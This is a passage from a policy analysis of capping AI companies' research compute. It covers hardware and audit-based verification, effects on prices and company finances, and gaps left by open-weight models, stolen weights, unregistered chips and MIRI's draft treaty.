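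Another advantage of a cap on all capabilities R&D is that the auditor doesn't have to separate an internal agent's work from the experiments it launches, because both count towards the same total. The auditor only has to identify which compute is used for capabilities R&D.

### Checks that do not depend on the company's records

An auditor could also collect evidence from the hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to verify rules on the use of thousands of AI chips. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use external devices that monitor network traffic or physical signals such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and intelligence agencies. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have not been tested rigorously. *Verification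 for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, gives a more positive assessment of agreements between states. It finds that existing hardware would be enough to verify some of them, though others would need major investment. Neither conclusion tells us much about research inference, because each tool provides evidence on a narrower question.

Power sensors can distinguish training from inference fairly well. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models left out of its training data. It works because training includes a backward pass and a weight update, which inference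 lacks. The update is the clearest sign, probably because the chip spends it waiting for memory and draws current in a recognisably quieter pattern.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a detector using only recordings of permitted work, in this case inference and idle time. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short recordings in which the chip was training. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One event is a poor basis for a rate, but if that rate held across 100,000 chips, inspectors would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour and would need to combine signals from many chips before acting. The method also depends on a complete recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left out idle time, the detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip sat idle.

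Kimpson's detector would treat both customer inference and research inference as normal, and there is no reason to think their power traces would differ in any useful way. The same is true of the cloud data that Ansari reviews. Classifiers that use power, network traffic and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy in cooperative settings, but they too only separate training from other work. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, lists the allocation of compute to training or inference, but not the purposes of inference, among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon.

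A meter or licence on the chip would show how much the chip has computed and whether it has permission to run. In one design that Ansari describes, each chip carries thousands of small security circuits with a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works. The chip stops when the allowance runs out unless a regulator renews it. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. In another design, a chip whose licence expires falls to 1% of its normal performance. Ansari cites an estimate that chip-makers would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. They would not be ready for a cap that began in January 2027.

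Even then, metering does not distinguish research from other uses. A regulator could limit rationing to the chips a company sets aside for research, but someone would still have to check that the company does no research on its other chips.

Limiting communication between chips is meant to keep them from training a large model together, but it would barely affect research agents. Ansari describes a proposal to hold traffic below 1 gigabyte a second outside an approved group of chips, and rates chip-level restrictions of this kind as speculative. If 100,000 H100-equivalents write 10 million tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, their total text output is 40 megabytes a second, a twenty-fifth of the limit. A group of chips big enough to serve a large model to customers is also big enough to run agents on it.

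Network monitoring and recomputation could both help check whether the work matches what the company declared. Baker and colleagues describe devices that would intercept the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared workload. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a record of everything that enters or leaves a cluster. The paper presents this record as raw evidence of how a company used its compute, and leaves others to decide whether the work was allowed.

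With such a record, a verifier could rerun a random sample of the declared jobs. This used to look unreliable for language models, because small rounding differences can make the same model give different outputs to the same input. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that modern inference software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the verifier knows the factors that affect them. A mismatch would then be evidence of a false declaration rather than noise. But a match shows only that a given model produced a given output from a given input, not who requested it.

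Two methods could prove which model did the work without revealing the model itself. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that lets a company commit to one model and then show that it produced a particular response. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help check compliance with pacing requirements. The other method is to run the model in a protected area of the chip that issues a signed statement of what it ran. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari thinks companies could meet a legal requirement for this within two or three years. Both methods suit a waiting period better than a cap, because a waiting period depends on which model is working. Neither would show whether the model was doing AI research.

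| Check | Separates training from inference? | Separates research from customer inference? |
|---|---|---|
| Audited company log | Yes | Yes, if the labels are right |
| Power sensors | Yes, in tests on single chips | No |
| Meter or licence on the chip | No | No |
| Limits on communication between chips | No, but they hinder large training runs | No |
| Network monitoring | Probably | Only if someone also analyses the text |
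| Recomputing samples | Yes, for the declared work | Only if someone also analyses the text |
| Proof of which model ran | Confirms inference by that model | No |

Researchers built most of these tools for a ban on training. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in checking that monitored chips only run permitted models. Lui worries that relying on such checks alone would leave no way to allow some training under agreed limits. The checks have a more basic limitation for a cap on research inference, because an agent that uses a permitted model to plan the next generation of models would pass them.

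### Reinforcement learning blurs the simpler distinction

Even the line between training and inference is less clear than the power tests suggest. Reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating rollouts, and a chip that only generates rollouts never runs a backward pass or updates any weights. If a company generated rollouts on separate chips, and this took 90% of the chip-hours, sensors would record 90% of the training run as inference.

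Network monitoring might distinguish inference for reinforcement learning from customer inference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains that the usual update assumes the model being trained produced the rollouts. The chips that generate them therefore need new weights repeatedly. For a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, every full refresh moves about a terabyte. Chips that serve customers can run the same weights for weeks, so large transfers of weights every few minutes would give an inspector good reason to ask about them. Research agents would not produce this traffic, because they run finished models just as customers do.

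### Reading the work itself

The purpose of an agent's work is easiest to find in the text it reads and writes. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research. Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that monitoring chip activity alone could enforce most realistic definitions of forbidden research. The better options include classifiers that read prompts, outputs and the agents' use of tools, and AI systems that review a company's code. Either could report only what bears on compliance and pass doubtful cases to a person, so inspectors would see few trade secrets.

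AI companies already run classifiers over their traffic to look for misuse, and Scher thinks they could fairly easily add AI research to the list. Proving to an outside inspector that the classifier covers everything would be much harder. Under a general ban, the classifier could flag AI research wherever it appears. A cap on a company's own research would also require a reliable record of whose account was used, because a university designing a neural network is still a customer.

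Researchers know why they started an agent, so they can supply some of the information missing from the text. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company. Staff interviews work in a similar way, and evaluators based inside the company could handle both interviews and whistleblower reports.

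Customer inference may be easier to verify than research inference. A paying customer has invoices, payments and usage records that the AI company does not control, and an auditor could compare a sample of them with the log. A regulator could then treat all compute as capabilities R&D unless the company showed that the compute had served customers, sat idle or been used for safety work that outsiders could inspect. The company would have to explain any gap in the records, which it is best placed to do. But free users leave no invoices, so a company with hundreds of millions of them would need other evidence that its traffic was real.

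## What would a cap do to paying customers?

A cap on research compute would probably help paying customers at first, because companies could use the freed chips to serve them. A cap on all inference would hurt customers, because AI companies already struggle to meet demand. Fears of shortages and higher prices mostly apply to a cap on all inference, which people often confuse with a research cap. A research cap would mainly hurt the companies and their investors, who are counting on revenue from better models to pay for enormous chip contracts.

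### How much customers already use

Anthropic earned more than three times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in the whole of 2025. *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, gives figures from the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing. In the table, first-quarter compute is the nine-month total minus the second and third quarters.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
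|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | About $3.4 billion | About $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

The compute figures include more than the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how Anthropic divides its chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on customer inference, a split of about 60 to 40. It took the first number from press reports and calculated the second from a reported gross margin of 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue, so it calls the estimates somewhat speculative. Among the smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax spent nearly four times as much on R&D compute as on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent about 20 times as much in the first half.

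OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, but research may be taking a larger share this year. According to Sacra, OpenAI spent $8.4 billion on inference in 2025 and projected $14.1 billion for 2026. The projection is about 28% of the $50 billion that Epoch AI gives for OpenAI's total compute spending this year. The two figures may not count the same things, and strong demand may have pushed inference spending above the projection.

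Customers would buy more if they could. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that paying Anthropic customers were hitting usage limits and outages because the company's servers could not keep up. Anthropic capped use at peak hours, and OpenAI responded by promising to double its own limits. Fortune (2025) reported that an OpenAI spokesman had told the Wall Street Journal in November 2025 that demand exceeded the available supply of compute.

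The best evidence of a shortage is how much Anthropic spent to relieve it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on chips it rented at short notice, about half of its compute bill for the quarter. Anthropic says this capacity costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. New inference capacity takes 18 to 24 months to become available after capital is pledged, according to the investment newsletter longyield.

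### A cap on all inference

Suppose a government froze a company's total inference for a year, and that customers would have doubled their use at current prices. That is a modest assumption for Anthropic, whose revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters. The price would have to rise until demand matched the fixed supply. The size of the increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of 1, the price would double. At 2 it would rise by 41%, and at 0.7 by 169%.

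The company might prefer to tighten usage limits, as Anthropic did in the spring, instead of raising prices. Either way, customers would get half of what they wanted. If the company did raise prices, then at an elasticity of 1 it would earn as much as if it had doubled its sales, without renting any more chips.

A freeze would also be a poor way to slow AI research. The company would have to divide a fixed amount of inference between its customers and its own agents. At OpenAI, the median researcher already uses $2,400 a day of inference that the company could have sold, and a company that values its agents that highly would probably cut customers' use first.

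Under a tax on all inference, customers would decide whether their tokens were worth the higher price, so the most valuable uses would continue. Calero, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, sees this as an advantage of taxes over caps, unless the customers willing to pay the most are also the riskiest. In that case, the tax would price out safer customers first. For example, an AI developer racing to improve its models would probably pay more for inference than a school would.

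A cap on all inference would meet resistance from many directions. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent chips to Anthropic, have invested in it, compete with it and use its models. A cap would reduce the value of the chips they rent out and of their investment, and could leave them short of Claude. Ordinary users would also notice immediately, and about 40 million of them are Anthropic customers who each bring in less than $100,000 a year.

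### A cap on research compute

A cap on research compute changes who uses a company's compute but not the total. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, customer inference rises from 19% of the company's compute to 51%, or 2.7 times as much. The AI Futures Project considers customer inference the clearest way for a company to earn money from the chips a cap frees. IFP would also have more of the industry's talent work on new uses for existing models.

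The company would probably have to cut its prices to sell 2.7 times as much inference. If the elasticity is ε, selling everything means multiplying the price by 2.7^(−1/ε), which multiplies revenue by 2.7^(1 − 1/ε). The table gives the results, using the unrounded ratio. The last column assumes that customers already want 50% more inference than they can get at today's prices.

| Elasticity | Change in price | Change in revenue | Change in revenue with 50% unmet demand |
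|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −76% | −35% | +17% |
| 1 | −63% | None | +50% |
| 2 | −39% | +64% | +101% |

Unmet demand makes a large difference because the company can sell the first part of its new capacity without lowering the price. Revenue then rises even at an elasticity of 0.7, where it would otherwise fall by about a third. The 50% figure is only an illustration, since companies don't publish how much use their limits prevent.

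Demand is also growing, which would shorten the period of low prices. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% in the third quarter. If customers' compute use grew at that pace at constant prices, it would fill 2.7 times the capacity in about eight months. Growth would probably be slower under a cap, though, because much of it comes from models getting better.

Nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that contract discounts and lower prices on new models cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. That amounts to a price cut of roughly 3%, while the volume of business grew by about half. Almost all of the growth must have had other causes, so these figures are little help in predicting the effect of a 60% cut. Axios notes that use has grown faster than the cost of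 compute has fallen, so total spending keeps rising. This hints at an elasticity above 1 over the long run, but the models also improved over the same period. The elasticity seems more likely than not to be above 1 after a year or so, once businesses have had time to find new uses, but it could easily be lower in the first few months.

The elasticity also depends on how many companies the cap covers. If only one company had spare chips to sell, it could win customers from its rivals with a fairly small price cut. If every leading company had to sell more at once, the new demand would have to come from people and businesses that were not yet buying, or from existing customers finding more uses for the models.

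A price cut would directly reach Anthropic's usage-based customers, who accounted for 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The other 21% came from subscribers, who would more likely get higher limits for the same monthly fee. A company like OpenAI, with more than a billion weekly ChatGPT users, could also use freed chips to improve its free service. That would bring in little money at first, but would let the company avoid some of the price cuts.

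Lower prices could make new capacity unprofitable. At the 40% gross margin reported for Anthropic in 2025, each dollar of sales required 60 cents of compute. After a 63% price cut, work that had sold for a dollar would sell for 37 cents. The company would still sell that work, because it has to pay for chips under contract whether or not it uses them, but it would have little reason to rent more until demand caught up. If the elasticity of demand were 2, the price would be 61 cents, just enough to cover the compute.

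A company might avoid the price cut by giving up chips instead. If Anthropic divided its compute as in Larsen and Dean's illustration, a cap would free 46% of it. Short-term rentals made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, but probably less than half of its chips, since they cost more per chip. The freed chips could therefore replace roughly all of those rentals. Letting the rentals lapse would have saved up to $5 billion in a quarter when Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million. Customers would be no better or worse off in this case.

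### What the companies would give up

AI companies spend heavily on research because they expect it to win customers later. Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho describe the view of Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that each model earns enough to cover its own R&D but the next one costs more than the surplus. A cap on research compute would break that cycle, and a company could look more profitable for a while by selling its existing models. It would lose out later, when its models were worse than they would have been without the cap.

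Anthropic regards that loss as serious. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the first version of the prospectus, reports that the company's central business plan is to "close the loop", meaning to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will not limit the pace of its research unilaterally. The company's slower growth in the third quarter gives the worry some support. He attributes the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared poorly with OpenAI's, although some people blamed a seasonal dip in use. A cap on every leading company would reduce this risk, because no competitor could use the same months to pull ahead.

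The contracts for future chips are harder to deal with. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure, with some payments due as late as 2045. Of this, $69.8 billion is due in the year to September 2027. About $378 billion more is due by the end of 2030, or about $115 billion a year. Sacra estimates that the company's revenue was running at $80 billion a year at the end of October. If a research cap left revenue at that level, the first year's payments would leave about $10 billion for staff and everything else. If revenue fell by 35%, to $52 billion, it would not cover those payments.

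Anthropic could survive such a year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public. But it could not last long without growth, and it can't easily return the chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) found that about 70% of an earlier $630 billion total was non-cancellable. According to Axios, Amodei has said that a company that buys too much compute could go bankrupt if demand falls short, and that there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much.

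OpenAI's plans also depend on growth. *OpenAI Tempers Compute Spending Target To $600 Billion* (Mathew, 2026) reports that the company told investors in February it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute through 2030, and forecast $280 billion of revenue by then. The earlier spending target was $1.4 trillion, so at least some of these plans can shrink. Sacra cites a September report that OpenAI projected $278 billion of negative free cash flow between 2026 and 2030. Investors financing losses on that scale have strong reasons to oppose anything that would make future models less valuable.

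A gradual cap would do less damage. If a government announced it a year or two ahead, companies could sign fewer contracts for research chips and have time to find customers for the rest. But people who expect rapid progress soon would not want to wait that long, and a research cap loses much of its effect if it starts late.

Less revenue could also mean less money for safety research, which companies pay for out of the same budget. This is a real concern at an elasticity of 0.7, but at 2 a company would have considerably more to spend. If the price of inference fell by 63%, each chip a company gave to safety researchers would also cost it 63% less in lost sales. Calero's tax on research compute would raise money that the government could spend on reducing risks.

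Some people in the industry might accept a cap on research compute, though they would never accept one on inference. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested moving more of the company's compute from R&D to inference. He adds that cynics might say Meta is better at distributing mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. The investor David Sacks, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, has argued for spending more compute on good products and less on a process that might become uncontrollable. Leicht also warns that if companies resist every carefully designed cap, alarmed politicians may impose a cruder one that forces them to put all their compute into serving customers.

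### Customers who do AI research

Customers would use some of the chips that a cap moved to them for AI research, as the academic and banking projects described at the start did. More importantly, some of the largest customers develop AI themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft use Anthropic's models while building their own, and Google is one of the companies a cap would be meant to slow. Smaller software companies also train models. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built one on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

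The size of this leak depends on how much of customers' use is AI research, which no company is known to have published. If it is 5%, raising customers' share of compute from 19% to 51% would raise their AI research from about 1% of the company's compute to 2.6%. That increase is far smaller than the 46 percentage points that the cap takes away from capabilities R&D.

A cap that covered only research inference would be much easier to undo through customers than a cap on all R&D compute. Research agents use about 3.5% of OpenAI's compute, on the earlier rough estimate. If the cap cut them in proportion to everything else, they would lose about 2.4 percentage points, and customers' extra research would replace two-thirds of that. If 10% of customers' use were AI research, it would more than replace the loss. Customers would still need other chips for their experiments, and they lack the company's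 unreleased models and private research code, so their work would do less for the leading models. But they could publish it, and a customer that was a rival developer could use its own results directly.

Lower prices would make the problem worse. An outside laboratory that spent $100 million a year on agents could run 2.7 times as many for the same money after a 63% price cut.

The customers that matter most are the other companies under the cap. Under Calero's rule, Google could rent Claude for its office staff but would have to count its AI researchers' use towards its own limit. An auditor could compare Google's count with the seller's record of each sale.

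For AI developers outside the cap, a regulator could start with account size. A customer who used $2,400 of inference a day, like the median OpenAI researcher, would spend about $880,000 a year. So an account of $1 million a year supports roughly one such researcher, and one of $10 million about eleven. Rijo reports that Anthropic had about 250 customers above $10 million in the year to September and more than 1,900 above $1 million. A company could reasonably ask a few hundred customers what they use its models for and check a sample of the answers. It would not have to monitor small accounts, such as that of a student learning to train a neural network.

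The largest accounts deserve most of the attention. Anthropic's top five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion each on average. That is about as much as all of OpenAI's researchers would use in a year, according to the earlier estimate. Most of this spending may well be unrelated to AI research, but a single customer could hide a very large research effort in its usage.

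A threshold in dollars would have to fall as prices fell, so a threshold in tokens, adjusted for more capable models, might work better. Customers could avoid either threshold by splitting their purchases among several accounts, or by buying through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, whose cloud services resell Claude. Those companies would have to run the same checks, and as AI developers themselves, they would have some reason to be lax.

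Companies may be reluctant to exclude customers because doing so costs them revenue. Anthropic estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Banning all customers from AI research would probably cost more than that, and would also block a lot of harmless work. Requiring large customers to declare their AI research, and refusing service only to capped companies that had used up their allowance, would close most of the gap and lose much less revenue.

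## Would a cap reach open-weight models, stolen models and unregistered chips?

A cap on the leading AI companies would leave more than half of the world's AI chips outside it, and it could not stop people from running models whose weights are already public. The effect depends on how many research agents would run outside the cap and how good they would be. Open-weight models are the biggest problem, because the best of them trail the leading public models by only a few months and there are plenty of chips outside the cap to run them. Theft and hidden chips would add to the problem, but an outsider needs a lot of hardware to gain much from either.

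### Who has the chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip-makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. About 16 million of them were working if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the working total. The five leading labs (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half.

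Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates for each of the five labs add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Google DeepMind had about 1.6 million, nearly as many as OpenAI, although the true figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million. The five labs' total is 38% of 16 million, so a cap on all five would leave about 10 million H100-equivalents outside it. On the earlier estimate, 100,000 H100-equivalents, about 1% of those outside the cap, can run agents that do the work of about 330,000 people.

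Those chips are already used to select social media posts and adverts, serve cloud customers, and run smaller companies' models and AI for fields such as biology and robotics. Anyone who wanted them for AI research would have to outbid their current users, although research agents may be valuable enough to justify the price.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They rent much of it to others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so a rule for chip owners would reach much further than a rule for AI developers. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $17.5 million. A cloud company should easily be able to notice customers of that size and ask what they are doing.

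The number of chips outside a cap is also growing. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic quadruple their compute in 2026 while the other three labs and the world as a whole triple theirs. The five labs' share then rises from 38% to 44%, but the number of chips outside those labs grows from about 10 million to 27 million H100-equivalents.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot control how many copies other people run. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the company still planned to publish the weights within days, so that other organisations could host the model. A limit on Moonshot's own chips would have done little to limit use of Kimi K3.

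Open-weight models are less capable than the best closed ones, but not by much. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag from the first day a public closed model matched its benchmark score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out in November, and the gap will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears.

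Other estimates are mostly longer:

- Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.
- Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) gives 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can finish.
- Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result of tests by a US government centre in April.
- On hacking skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the gap in the title, while Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

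Raschka points out that companies may reach a given score privately before they release a model. So the gap between open-weight models and the agents used inside the leading companies is probably longer than these comparisons suggest.

A lag of a few months makes chips outside the cap less useful, but not harmless. If the research a chip can do with the best available model doubles every three months, a chip running a three-month-old model does half as much as one running the newest, and a chip running a six-month-old model does a quarter as much. If the doubling takes a year, they do 84% and 71% as much. Even if each outside chip does only a quarter as much, 4% of them would match 100,000 H100-equivalents running the newest model.

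Open-weight models cause more trouble for a waiting period than for a compute cap. Under a nine-month wait, a company's permitted models would probably be worse than those its researchers could download for free. Even under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, they would be only about as good. A waiting-period rule would therefore have to bar any model above a given level of capability from AI research, whoever trained it. A compute cap avoids this problem because it counts a company's chips whatever model they run.

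Running the largest open models still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At one byte per weight, storing them would take the memory of 38 H100s. Companies, universities and governments can afford that, but few individuals can.

A cap could also shorten the lag. If the leading companies slowed to 30% of their usual pace while open-weight developers kept theirs, a four-month gap would close in less than six months. It would probably take longer in practice, because open-weight developers learn from the leaders' discoveries and would have fewer to learn from. But a cap meant to last for years would have to include open-weight developers, and American law could not do that alone because the strongest of them are Chinese.

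Governments could also ban new open-weight releases above some level of capability. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would not recall weights people have already downloaded.

### Stolen models

Stolen weights would give an outsider the same model that a company's own researchers use, possibly one the company has not released. The thief would still need chips to run it. With 1,000 H100-equivalents, they could run agents that do the work of about 3,300 people.

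A thief gains only as much as the stolen model improves on the best open-weight one. On the figures above, a lead of three to six months makes each chip between 1.2 and 4 times as productive, so stealing the model would help about as much as having up to four times as many chips. The gain would be larger if the stolen model were far ahead of the best open-weight one.

A small group would also struggle to test its agents' ideas. At 30% of peak speed, 1,000 H100s would need more than five weeks for one training run of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. If experiments limit progress as much as the earlier evidence suggests they might, thousands of stolen copies would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

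Theft therefore matters most when the thief already has many chips. A cap would increase this danger because it limits how many copies the model's owner can run. Under a 15% cap at the end of 2025, OpenAI could have used about 260,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities R&D. If a third of those ran agents, a thief with more than 85,000 H100-equivalents could run more copies of OpenAI's model for research than OpenAI could. Few organisations have that many chips, and renting them would cost about $1.5 billion a year, so the most likely thieves are governments and large companies.

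Under a cap, a stolen model would also stay close to the frontier for longer, because the frontier would move more slowly. This is a good reason to tighten security before a cap begins. *Keep the Future Human* argues that risk assessments should assume even closed models will spread unless there is very high assurance that they will stay secure.

### Unregistered chips

No worldwide register of AI chips exists, so a cap would depend on companies declaring the chips they use. Undeclared chips would go uncounted, whatever model they ran. The most detailed proposal for a register is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. It would leave sites of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored and require governments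 to find all larger sites.

The table compares sites of different sizes with Aguirre's proposed speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s for a single AI system, or about 100,000 H100s. The work figures use the earlier estimate that one H100-equivalent does the work of 3.3 people, which could be ten times too high or too low.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Share of the 10^20 FLOP/s limit | Work its agents could do | How easily governments could find it, according to Scher and colleagues |
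|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016% | About 50 people | Exempt from monitoring |
| 100 | 0.1% | 330 people | May be quite difficult |
| 1,000 | 1% | 3,300 people | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 10% | 33,000 people | Probably easily |
| 100,000 | 100% | 330,000 people | Easily |

The speed limit is about 6,300 times the speed of the largest exempt site when both are measured in 16-bit operations. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts 8-bit operations, and an H100 can do twice as many of those. If the same numerical limit applied to 8-bit operations, it would be only about 3,200 times the site's speed.

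Exempt sites pose little threat at present. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so it would take more than 6,000 sites and about $3 billion of chips to equal one system at the limit. A site with 16 H100s also could not hold Kimi K3.1 Pro in its chips' memory, so its agents would have to use a smaller model. The definition of a monitored cluster includes chips "networked to perform workloads together", which might cover a group of small sites whose agents work on one project.

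Sites of about 1,000 chips are a bigger concern, because each could do the work of thousands of people and governments might not find it. A hundred such sites would together reach the speed limit. The total number of undeclared chips matters more than the size of each site, because research agents can work together from scattered sites.

Nobody has a reliable count of the chips smuggled past export controls, or of those that would stay off a register for other reasons. Even Epoch AI's estimate of the chips in use at the end of 2025 varies by 4 million, depending on how long installation takes. If 1% of the 16 million chips were undeclared, they could run agents that do the work of about 530,000 people, or about 53,000 if only 0.1% were.

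Scher and colleagues stress that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the total. The distinction matters because new chips would be much easier to register than old ones. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the undeclared share would shrink quickly as production grew. But the old chips would keep working until they wore out or became too inefficient to be worth running, typically after a few years.

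### What MIRI's draft would do

The draft treaty aims to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until people know how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join later. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

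These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The exemption for small sites fits the training limits well, because 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

Countries would have 120 days to move all larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of them, with updates at least every 90 days. A big data centre could stay in place under private ownership, but the owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. Countries would also give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

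The draft would ban or control research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, research on training across scattered sites, and work on better AI chips. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. This method works less well when a few people can direct thousands of AI agents, because agents have no employment to track.

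The draft treaty does not limit the amount of inference on existing models, and companies could keep running services such as ChatGPT in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues accept that it is not feasible to stop people from using weights published before the treaty. Instead, the draft would limit further training of any existing model to 10^23 FLOP, to prevent large improvements.

An agent that does banned research would still break the rules, so the draft restricts research inference by its purpose. Scher and colleagues admit that research inference is much harder to check than training. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to make the problem urgent. But they wrote that once models could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference too, using more invasive measures. METR's findings at Anthropic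 suggest that governments may already need such controls.

MIRI's *Summary* explains that the draft requires a facility to shut down if inspectors cannot verify that its chips are not doing prohibited training or research. Taken literally, this could have much the same effect as a ban on inference for customers with privacy agreements, because inspectors might be unable to verify what the chips are doing without reading the text.

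### How the safe margin shrinks

Better software would make the exemption for small sites less safe over time, just as it weakens training thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computation needed to train a model of a given capability falls about threefold each year, so governments would have to cut the permitted size just as fast to keep the same margin of safety.

Cheaper chips add to the problem. Aguirre cites a study which found that the cost of a given level of computing performance fell by about 30% a year. The table combines the two trends, starting from 16 H100s that cost $500,000.

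| Years after the rule starts | Chips that can train what 16 H100s could at the start | Their price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100-equivalents | $500,000 |
| 1 | 5.3 | $117,000 |
| 2 | 1.8 | $27,000 |
| 3 | 0.6 | $6,400 |
| 4 | 0.2 | $1,500 |

An H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, according to MIRI's summary, so by the fourth year an ordinary home computer could do the job. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and they think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for banning some research as well as large training runs. Progress could also come in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

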